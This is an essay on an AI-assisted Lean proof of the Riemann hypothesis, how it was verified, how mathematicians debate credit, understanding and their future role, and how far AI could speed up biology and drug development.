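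Nobody could prove that version, but a true statement weaker than the intended one would be worse, because a proof of it would pass. Buzzard found that OpenAI had published Lean code with about 290 of its October papers, and that in about 38 of these the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed so.

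For the Riemann hypothesis this check was fairly easy, because experts had already written the statement into Mathlib and vetted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces it. Put into words, it is:

> For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The only surprise is the mention of 1, where the zeta function has no value. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there and the statement excludes it. Other theorems are much harder to check in this way. In October the company Axiom proved in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement alone needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them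 carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a mistake in the list would make the statement false and so impossible to prove.

Buzzard's other three questions are whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files without error and found that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms. Other people wrote a separate file containing just the statement of the theorem, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

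The last question was serious because Lean had recently had a bug that could have let a false proof through. Several people therefore checked every step with other programs, some written in different programming languages. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can never accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. One of them checked the whole proof in three minutes and 15 seconds. The day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

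Even here machines did most of the work, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude's help. The essential human part was small. If people had not read the definitions, the theorem would have been just as true, but nobody would have had good grounds for calling it the Riemann hypothesis. A machine could also compare the formal statement with the textbooks, and might well do it better. But if the two differed subtly, mathematicians would still have to say which one they had meant.

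### How much Alpöge mattered

Two days after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that many people believed AI had solved the problem alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have done so. Alpöge is an exceptionally talented mathematician who understands AI, and he guided the work for months. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) summarises a similar point by the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasts those months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

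Others give the machine more of the credit. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, thinks Alpöge himself gave it more, and Alpöge did write that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Yates expects people to look back on the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking.

These views can be reconciled, since Alpöge may have contributed less than Claude and still have been necessary. One way to find out would be to test whether Claude could find a proof without him, but nobody has reported trying. The closest thing to such a test is Claude's earlier attempt, which failed. That supports Marcus, but Claude had less to work with then because OpenAI had not yet published the result with which Alpöge's timeline begins.

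Another discovery from the same autumn counts against Marcus's more general claim about current AI. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether any set of yes-or-no choices satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Most computer scientists believed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of choices. Anthropic's paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster method, and the company reports that an internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's AI independently refuted the same belief. People still chose the problem, though, and 3-SAT may suit machines better than number theory does.

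So Marcus may well be right about this proof, but Alpöge's guidance could be as temporary as that of the freestyle chess players, who improved their engines' results for about a decade. Marcus also wrote on 22 November that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques or concepts, but that claim is already out of date. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that by the end of the month Axiom had extended the method to a still more general hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though the result depends on three published theorems that Axiom hasn't yet put into Lean.

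Marcus is more persuasive about why mathematics suits these systems. Lean can check at once whether a step in a proof is valid, and medicine and business have nothing comparable. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, starts from the same observation, but he expects the methods to work on anything that people can definitely test, which he thinks includes making AI better at building AI.

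### A proof that nobody has read

When Alpöge had the AI write the argument out in ordinary language, the result ran to more than 250,000 pages. TechSpot quotes him calling it a "massive, unreadable travesty of 'slop'". McBurnett quotes Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why" the theorem is true.

Some philosophers think this means that something essential is missing. De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians have nearly always been able to understand proofs and pass them on to each other. Anyone with the training could work through a proof and be convinced without taking another person's word for it. Proofs also contained ideas that helped people prove other things. In their view, a proof has to be intelligible and shareable, and it should give people insight, which 17 million lines of code don't.

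Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raised a related worry a week before Alpöge's announcement. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he writes that he believes results checked in Lean but regards this as "basically an appeal to authority". He thinks that, strictly speaking, he doesn't know OpenAI's theorems are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

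That is a demanding standard. Mathematicians have cited the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups for decades without reading its 15,000 or so pages. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians have to trust each other in practice, but say that a reader can always check a proof in principle. In a way, this is also true of Alpöge's proof, because anyone with a sufficiently powerful computer can repeat the checks by following the instructions on Sutherland's page, without trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. People who check a long argument by hand have to trust their own concentration, while people who repeat these checks have to trust the checking programs, which several teams wrote independently.

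A readable argument can still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo had written it without AI and said it was far from finished. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their AI agents translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis, so the draft didn't establish anything about the primes.

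It therefore seems that people now know the Riemann hypothesis is true. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers a Lean certificate the strongest check available. The hundreds of theorems that depended on the hypothesis now hold unconditionally, and mathematicians can use them without knowing why the hypothesis is true, just as people can cross a bridge that an inspector has tested with a lorry. De Toffoli and Duede are right, though, that mathematicians wanted more than this. The group at the Harvard workshop didn't mind who solved their problems, but they wanted to read the solution.

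Machine proofs can be readable. In early November the company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be. It implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, quantum computers can't use exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. The company's research system, running an Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had since gone through the proof and understood it. Researchers also posted simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days. The Riemann proof is hard to read partly because of its subject. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

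### What experts have understood since

People began shortening the proof almost at once. On 25 November researchers at Anthropic posted a version with 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. (McBurnett gives about 300,000 lines for the company's rewrite, perhaps because he counted an earlier draft.) Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 265-page explanation of the original and then a 45-page outline of the shorter version. On 1 December the Cambridge number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the lecture theatre.

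The overall plan of the proof is now reasonably clear. It constructs a large family of automorphic forms and measures a kind of volume for it in two ways. The first gives a ceiling, which gets lower the further the primes stray from their expected number. The second gives a floor, for much the same reason that a nonzero whole number can't be smaller in size than 1. Both contain the same enormous quantity, which cancels when you compare them, so nobody has to calculate it. Because the ceiling can't be below the floor, the comparison limits how far the primes can stray.

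That is an outline, and experts still have to work out why many of its parts hold. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University wrote a 73-page account that identifies each step accepted without verification. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler, and thinks real difficulty in mathematics is a sign that people are still using the wrong concepts.

Machines are also doing much of this work. Adriazola directed Claude in drafting his account, and Rubinstein directed three AI systems in writing his long explanation. Writing an explanation is therefore an instrumental contribution, and people may soon not need to make it. But if the aim is for people to understand why the primes behave as they do, some people have to follow the explanation themselves, and a better machine can only make that easier for them. In the statement announcing the proof, Alpöge wrote that he intended to do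 his best to understand it.

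## What mathematicians say is still theirs to do

In April 2026 David Bessis, who had left mathematical research more than 15 years earlier, imagined an AI company proving the Riemann hypothesis within a year, in two million lines of Lean. He wrote that mathematicians should start saying now whatever they would want to say when that happened. He quoted the passage in *Beyond the theorem economy* (2026), three days after the real proof appeared. The proof came sooner than he had imagined and was more than eight times as long.

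Since June, mathematicians had published declarations, essays and new conference rules about what remains for them now that machines can outdo them at proving theorems, the work their profession prizes most. Some of their claims are that people do a task better, which a better machine would make false. Others are that a task is worth having people do, however well a machine does it. The two are easy to confuse, because someone who says that people should write the textbooks might mean either.

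### Tao's five stages

In his essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), based on a lecture he gave in July, Terence Tao asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics. He then asks what mathematicians wanted from research in the first place. His partial list includes solving problems, building theories, understanding the world, sustaining a community, training the next generation and creating works of lasting beauty.

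In the past, progress on one of these goals usually brought progress on the others. Somebody might develop a new technique to solve a hard problem. Other researchers would then take it up, teach it to students and write textbooks about it, and sometimes it turned out to be useful elsewhere. The profession could therefore advance the other goals just by rewarding people for solving problems.

Tao fears that AI will break the connection between proving good theorems and knowing a lot of mathematics, through Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A department that hired whoever had proved the best theorems used to get someone who knew a lot of mathematics, because there was hardly any other way to prove them, but now it might get someone who is good at writing prompts.

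He gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to cause this. Generative AI is designed to produce output that looks satisfactory, so it is good at producing work that looks right but isn't. AI companies also profit from achievements that are easy to measure and quote. Lean largely prevents incorrect proofs from passing as correct. But a correct proof used to come with a person who understood it, and Lean doesn't check whether anyone does.

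Tao then works out what mathematicians mean when they say they want problems solved. He starts with the simplest answer, finds what is wrong with it, and adds to it until he has five stages:

1. Proof generation: somebody, or some program, finds an argument.
2. Verification: people or programs establish that the argument is correct.
3. Exposition: somebody writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
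4. Acceptance: referees, editors and other mathematicians digest the result and build on it.
5. Canonicalization: the result enters the textbooks in its most natural form, with the right proof instead of the first one.

Tao thinks only proof generation was ever an explicit goal. AI has already sped up generation and verification, and he expects it to become much better at exposition, but he worries that it may write too smoothly. Human authors leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. Tao's copy of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain is covered in frustrated notes, but working through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and in time he sought them out. His worry applies to how AI writes now. A system that had watched thousands of students get stuck could put the warnings in the right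 places, possibly better than Bourgain did.

Tao is firmest about the last two stages, acceptance and canonicalization. Authors and their tools can encourage acceptance but can't produce it, because it consists of other people absorbing the result. He would let software filter out poor submissions but doesn't think journals can do without human referees. Canonicalization requires broad agreement on what belongs in the definitive theory of a subject, which the community reaches slowly. Tao considers it the most valuable stage and the one least suited to AI. He notes that AI systems learned their mathematics from theories people had already organised in this way.

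Some of these claims are true by definition. A community hasn't accepted a result until its members have, even if an AI referee that never misses an error has approved it. Whether a textbook is good is a separate question from whether mathematicians agree on it, and a machine could write one they agree on.

If AI speeds up only the early stages, proofs will pile up waiting for the later stages. Tao calls this "proof indigestion". The website that collects Paul Erdős's problems already has dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but often no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for them. Tao wants the profession to give less prestige to being first and more to exposition and refereeing. He suggests that mathematicians should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He also suggests that a proof no person can explain is incomplete even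 if a computer has verified it, as the Riemann proof was when it came out.

### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Joseph Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only a few months before, and now lamented how far the situation had deteriorated.

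The medallists say that AI companies harm mathematics by treating its open problems as a benchmark, when solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for understanding. They say companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or crediting the earlier work behind them. The medallists add that ideas conceived by AI would "never become fully alive" unless willing mathematicians developed them and passed them on. Within five days the letter had more than 7,200 signatures.

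Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the letter but didn't sign it. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to gain understanding to those who want to solve problems and value understanding mainly because it helps. Gowers doesn't want to tell the problem-solvers, among whom he seems to count himself, that their temperament is wrong. They also have the most to lose, since machines have taken over problem-solving, which is their aim and not just their method.

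He does agree that people learn from attempting a problem. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began with the differences between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 differ by 7, 19, 37, 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18, 24, which differ by 6 each time. He found that repeatedly taking differences ends in a constant for any power. This didn't prove the theorem, and a machine that simply gave him a proof would not have helped him. But when a teacher later covered these differences, he understood them far better for having found the pattern himself.

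Other critics accuse the profession of not living by the values in the letter. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees in one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that understanding is the point, but says that departments count papers and journals compete for results. He thinks it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. An earlier petition warned that people working on the same result as an AI "may be forced to abruptly abort" their projects, and Ethan Sussman asks in *Only Anatevka* (2026) who would be forcing them.

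Mathematicians abandon half-finished proofs after a machine publishes its own, because the credit goes to whoever is first. If understanding were all that mattered, those proofs would still be worth finishing, especially if they were easier to follow than the machine's. But young mathematicians who need jobs have to produce what employers count, whatever they care about most, so this behaviour is better evidence of what employers reward than of what mathematicians value.

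### Credit, talks and jobs

With the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, mathematicians had already tried to settle who should get the credit. The declaration grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands the year before and makes 23 recommendations to mathematicians, their organisations, funders and policymakers. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* reports that the chair of the union's publishing committee said AI offers fantastic possibilities as an honest research assistant, but that by far the larger part of what is going on is "a total mess". The declaration recommends that mathematicians disclose their use of AI, put effort into finding and citing the sources of the AI's ideas, and reserve both credit and responsibility for humans.

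The declaration's rule is easier to defend for responsibility than for credit, since it is unclear whether an AI system can answer for a mistake. Claude made the decisive suggestion about the length of the chain in the Riemann proof, as Alpöge has said. He can't fairly take credit for it, and the declaration doesn't allow Claude to have it either. The honest way to follow the rule is to disclose where the idea came from and let nobody claim credit for it.

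Employers still have to decide whom to hire. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), Matt Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, sees a consensus emerging that journals should judge a paper's mathematics regardless of how much of it AI contributed. He agrees, but asks who will then evaluate the mathematicians, since hiring committees have long relied on journals to do that.

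Qi Guo, in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), proposes giving mathematicians no credit for anything that standard AI tools could have reproduced, even if they did it by hand. They would still get credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility. Oddly, a mathematician's contribution would then shrink whenever a company released a better model. If AI became better at everything else on Guo's list, people would get credit only for taking responsibility.

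The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 to test whether authors understand their papers. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers argue that AI has made it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them, and that people who do so can't answer basic questions at a conference meant for researchers to learn from each other. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. Its public list had 1,665 papers before the videos were due, even though each author could submit at most five.

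Every STOC paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author, visible on screen, explains the main ideas and difficulties. The *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. The organisers will treat a paper without a video as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The call for papers also requires all listed authors to be human and to take responsibility for the contents.

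A video is a measure too, so Goodhart's law applies to it. An author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask a question. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT propose that the profession give up its "ownership culture", in which a mathematician's standing depends on publications and on being first, and instead value understanding, judgement, vision and communication. Universities would hire people and examine graduate students largely through sustained contact, which is harder to fake than a video. This would include talks, discussions, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work. Papers would still count, but not as decisive evidence of ability. Etingof and Gerovitch also outline research laboratories where people think together in groups and use AI carefully, checking what it produces.

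*Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) makes a similar case about the doctoral thesis, which examiners treated as a reasonable sign that a student was ready for research. It recommends teaching students to work together, including how to explain what they only partly understand and recognise when someone else has better judgement.

Hearing a candidate out for days takes far more of an expert's time than reading a list of publications, and it may favour people who are quick and confident in conversation. But unlike Guo's rule, these proposals assess a mathematician's understanding, which doesn't diminish when a better model comes out. It is less clear whether universities will pay for that understanding. Etingof and Gerovitch expect them to, but some of their reasons, such as endowments that can't easily go to anything else, suggest only that the jobs will take a while to disappear.

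### If AI also has better taste and teaches better

The programmer Fernando Borretti, in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* (2026), thinks that nearly all of these hopes are ways to cope. He published the essay the day after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. He argues that machines will either do better or make unnecessary each thing people say they will still do, including directing the AI, teaching what it finds, organising its results and understanding them.

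He admits that he has stated all this as certain for simplicity. It depends on AI continuing to improve as it has for about six years. He thinks the best counterargument is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, so taste and other things that are hard to check may improve more slowly. But he doubts that this will hold for long, because so much money and talent is going into the problem.

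Slides for a class by Yang, Mulat and Chen distinguish two types of mathematical superintelligence. In the first, AI does better than people, but people and AI together do better still. In the second, adding people makes no difference. Freestyle chess seems to have gone from the first to the second in about a decade. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue about the future of mathematics departments, one speaker suggests that demand for human expertise could grow if AI greatly increases the mathematics people can produce and use. That is plausible while people still improve the result, but Borretti assumes a later stage in which they no longer do.

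**Choosing the problems.** Borretti expects that a person who chooses a direction for the AI will eventually get worse results than one who only gives it a proof checker and pays for its use. Etingof and Gerovitch accept that AI may become better than people at formulating and prioritizing questions. The claim that people are better at choosing problems may therefore stop being true.

Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, defends human choice in another way in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026). When proofs were scarce, a mathematician who proved something difficult rarely had to explain why it mattered. Now that machines can supply proofs, mathematicians have to decide openly what they find worthwhile. When outsiders accuse them of moving the goalposts, Braverman replies that this is their job. If alchemy were invented and the price of gold collapsed, nobody would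 accuse the appraisers of cheating. Theorems are all equally true and most have no direct practical use, so their significance comes from the value people give them. Braverman writes that "humans are the ultimate reference point, not a runner being chased". AI can help people explore the options, but it can't decide what matters to them.

This argument holds however much AI improves, because it doesn't depend on people being good at choosing. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes mathematicians who keep finding what AI does badly and working on that. Unlike Braverman's mathematicians, they have to move to new work as AI improves.

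But his argument may secure only a small role for mathematicians. Suppose an AI knew their tastes so well that they always preferred its choice of problem to their own. They would still be the ones who liked or disliked the result, but after a while they might only be approving the AI's choices. His argument also applies mainly to mathematics that people pursue for its own sake. If the purpose is to design a drug, patients and doctors have at least as much claim as mathematicians to say what matters.

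Braverman adds that a community can be a credible reference point only if plenty of its members are actively doing the work. That may be more than good judgement requires, since many people judge music well without composing any. But they do have to listen to it, so mathematicians would probably have to keep reading and following proofs even if they no longer discovered them.

**Teaching.** Borretti expects AI to teach better than people. Etingof and Gerovitch answer that students have had excellent free lectures for years, and more recently AI tutors, yet still go to universities because people are social. That is decent evidence, but students also go to universities for degrees, and a recorded lecture can't notice that you are confused. If AI becomes clearly better at explaining, a human teacher will still offer company and the example of someone who found the subject worth spending much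 of their life on, which only some students will want.

AI is less likely to take over the student's part than the teacher's. Tao says that producing correct homework doesn't achieve the goal of training a mathematician, so he would restrict AI quite tightly in education. The student has to do the learning, however good the tutor is. In the case of Gowers's puzzle about differences of cubes, a wise machine tutor would have given him the puzzle without the answer.

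**Organising the results.** Tao thinks canonicalization is the stage least suited to AI. Borretti calls the hope that people will keep it a "nice cope" and predicts that machines will be the better architects. He may be right about the architecture, since a machine could try out different versions of a theory on human readers and keep the one they learned from fastest. But it couldn't agree to the result on their behalf. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, describes an opportunity that would also remain, for each person to reshape the material until it makes sense to them. This may add nothing new to the subject, but it would still be worth doing for the reader's sake.

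**Understanding.** Borretti's argument is strongest here. He predicts that some AI systems will do the mathematics, others will turn it into science, and still others will turn the science into engineering. "No human needs to understand any of it", he writes, and he expects firms that employ people to understand it to lose to firms that don't. People would then live among marvellous devices without knowing how they work.

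Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, the other contributor to the Proofs and Prompts page, finds a similar prospect much less gloomy. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific problem, but now people can find their position by satellite without any expertise, and nobody regrets the change.

If the machines are reliable, Borretti and Nguyen are probably right that most users of mathematics won't need anyone to understand it. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, insist that people must remain responsible for understanding results, judging their value and standing behind them. But that is a proposal about how to use mathematics in important decisions, and a society would have to enforce it against competitors who ignored it. (Whether people need to understand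 AI in order to stay in control of it is a larger question than mathematics can settle.)

Neither of them shows that understanding isn't worth having. The mathematicians who packed Thorne's lecture on the Riemann proof wanted to understand it, even though they could use the theorem without doing so. A more serious threat is Borretti's prediction that the frontier will move so far from elementary mathematics that nobody could reach it in a lifetime. That would end human understanding of new mathematics, whatever its value. But the distance isn't fixed. Calculus was once at the frontier, and teenagers now learn it at school because later mathematicians found better ways to explain it. An AI that did teach and organise better than people would also shorten the distance, though nobody knows whether it would do so as fast as other systems lengthened it.

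**Doing mathematics anyway.** Borretti takes the comparison with chess more seriously than the other arguments, but thinks it fails because nobody needs the results of chess games, whereas a machine that does better mathematics is useful to science. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) similarly rejects AI-free mathematics as an academic field, because anyone who cares about applications can't ignore discoveries made with AI. It accepts that recreational and competitive mathematics will have their own standards.

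If people's theorems were no longer useful, engineers would stop asking for them, but people could still prove theorems for pleasure. Borretti argues that very few people can keep up an activity for long without feeling useful or having others take an interest. He still writes code in his spare time, but he wonders whether anyone would use an elegant library if he wrote one. His argument seems true, so mathematicians would need each other as an audience. Chess players have one in their clubs and tournaments. Mathematics has student competitions, but nothing similar for research. Money may be less of an obstacle than it looks, since Braverman puts the whole academic research community in the United States at about 8,000 people.

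### How progress could stall

Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, accepts the same premise as Borretti but describes how mathematical progress might stall anyway. He spoke in August 2026 at a meeting hosted by OpenAI, where everyone had agreed to assume that AI would become robustly superhuman at mathematics. Litt says that the scenario in his talk, published as *The End of Mathematics* (2026), isn't a prediction and that he expects people to adapt.

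The story begins with trends he could already see. Mathematicians were posting far more papers but asking and answering fewer questions on MathOverflow, a site where they help each other. People using similar AI models were also solving the same problems. Three groups had proved a conjecture by Uriel Feige at almost the same time and in much the same way, and two of them disclosed that AI had found the result.

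In the 2027 Litt describes, the profession still rewards papers and theorems, so the best career strategy is to repeatedly ask an AI to pick conjectures, try to solve them and check the work. This can produce several short papers a day, which hardly anyone reads, including their authors. Mathematicians also stop discussing unfinished work, because a model can reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas and someone else can publish first. Several colleagues had already told Litt that they were keeping quiet for this reason. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports the same fear among mathematicians who see their field as a "dark forest".

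The 2028 that Litt imagines is better in some ways. Translating mathematics into Lean takes little effort, and machines find and repair many errors in old papers. Litt doubts that people will be needed to check that the formal statements match the intended ones. Mathematicians grow surer that results are true but lose touch with the ideas behind them. From 2029 the models also build the theories and propose the conjectures. Perhaps people still direct the models towards questions that people find interesting. Litt asks who is engaging with the work and how anyone is training the next generation.

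On Borretti's view this wouldn't be a stall, because the machines would go on using each other's theorems. Litt counts something as progress only if it reaches people. They disagree about what mathematics is for, and no improvement in AI would resolve that.

Litt's story is useful because the damage in it comes from the profession's own rewards, long before the machines can do everything. A department that hired people for what they could explain would remove most of the reason to play the slot machine and some of the reason for secrecy. In a follow-up, *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), Litt looks to the field's institutions to deepen human understanding. The evidence since August is mixed. Experts quickly started explaining the Riemann proof, but results that fewer people care about can be left waiting, as some proofs on the Erdős site have been.

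## Speeding up biology and the search for cures

In biology, a machine that reasons far better than any person would still depend on cells, animals and patients for much of its evidence. A computer program could check a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis in minutes, but to test a new medicine, somebody has to take it and researchers have to wait for the results. Biology is therefore a good place to ask how much intelligence can achieve by itself.

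### Amodei's forecast

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, is the best-known optimistic forecast. He predicts that "powerful AI" would bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work by itself for weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. The system would have no body, but it could operate laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to do. He expects the results to include treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

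Amodei bases this on how biology has advanced so far. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress. One example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Amodei thinks someone better at connecting what people already know could make hundreds of discoveries like this, and that AI could make them at least ten times as fast.

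CRISPR is weaker evidence for this than it seems. It consists of repeated stretches of DNA with other sequences between them. In 2005 researchers worked out that many of these sequences came from viruses, largely because other people had by then read the DNA of enough viruses for them to find the matches. A genius studying the same DNA in 1990 would have had very few viral sequences to compare it with.

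Amodei does accept that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and lists five things that limit it:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Greater intelligence might not help much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
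- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, starting with measurements a million times more precise gives only about 20 more days of useful prediction, because 2²⁰ is about a million.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people all slow things down. Sometimes they should, but Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears have needlessly held back nuclear power, for example.
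- **Physical law.** Nothing can travel faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

The data biologists have can also mislead them. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* gives the example of metformin, a common diabetes drug. In 2011 researchers reported a genetic variant that predicted who would respond to it. A year later a study of people at risk of diabetes found no such effect, and then an analysis that pooled five groups of patients found it again. A more intelligent analyst might have designed better studies, but couldn't have settled the question from the first one alone.

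Because of these limits, Amodei predicts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. A century of progress in one year would require too many experiments to work the first time. He concedes that researchers might double the human lifespan within the ten years he considers without knowing it, because a treatment that lets 60-year-olds live to 150 would take 90 years to test fully unless biologists found a reliable way to measure ageing sooner.

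In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay from early 2026, keeps the same definition but puts such AI one or two years away, or possibly considerably further. The Riemann proof meets one of his criteria, proving unsolved theorems, but no system clearly meets the full definition yet, so the five to ten years he predicted have not begun.

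His company's plans have also become more ambitious. In February 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* described how AI agents could take over slow analysis and coordination so that people could perhaps make the breakthroughs. By September, Anthropic was reporting a discovery by the agents themselves.

### Why faster thinking may not bring a much faster cure

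Suppose AI can speed up only a share p of a process, and makes that share s times faster. If the whole process used to take one unit of time, the part that AI can't speed up still takes 1 − p, and the rest now takes p/s. The overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

In a hypothetical ten-year drug programme, researchers spend two years on thinking, which includes choosing what to target in the body, designing a molecule and analysing results. Laboratory and animal tests take another two years, trials in people take five, and the regulator's review takes one. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, then p is 0.2 and s is 10, so the speed-up is 1/(0.8 + 0.02), or about 1.2, and the programme takes 8.2 years. Even if the thinking took no time, the programme would still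 take eight years.

If AI speeds up several stages by different amounts, the new times simply add up:

| What AI speeds up | Years of thinking | Years of lab and animal tests | Years of trials and review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Thinking, 10 times | 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| Also the laboratories, 4 times | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| Also trials and review, 2 times | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
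| Trials and review, 6 times instead | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.7 | 5.9 |

Once AI has sped up the thinking and robots run the laboratories, trials and review take up about 90% of the remaining time. Any further speedup therefore depends largely on whether AI can shorten them.

Amodei thinks AI can speed up clinical trials, because trials are slow mainly when drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it is worth taking. The number of patients a trial needs generally falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works five times as well needs about a twenty-fifth as many patients. Regulators also move faster when a benefit is obvious. Amodei points out that they approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, and thinks they could have done it in about two.

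Covid was an unusually favourable case, though. The virus was infecting so many people that trials with tens of thousands of volunteers soon had enough cases to compare. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would have to run for years to see who developed the disease. A very effective drug can also have rare side effects. If it seriously harms one person in 10,000, researchers need to give it to about 30,000 people to be 95% sure of seeing even one case.

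Amdahl's law describes how soon one drug arrives, whereas Amodei's forecast also depends on how many programmes can run at once. If researchers could run ten programmes where they now run one, patients would wait just as long for the first new drug but would get ten times as many. Better choices of which drugs to test would also help, because roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to three in ten, the same number of trials and volunteers would produce three times as many medicines, even if no trial were shorter. This seems the most plausible way for intelligence alone to make a large difference soon.

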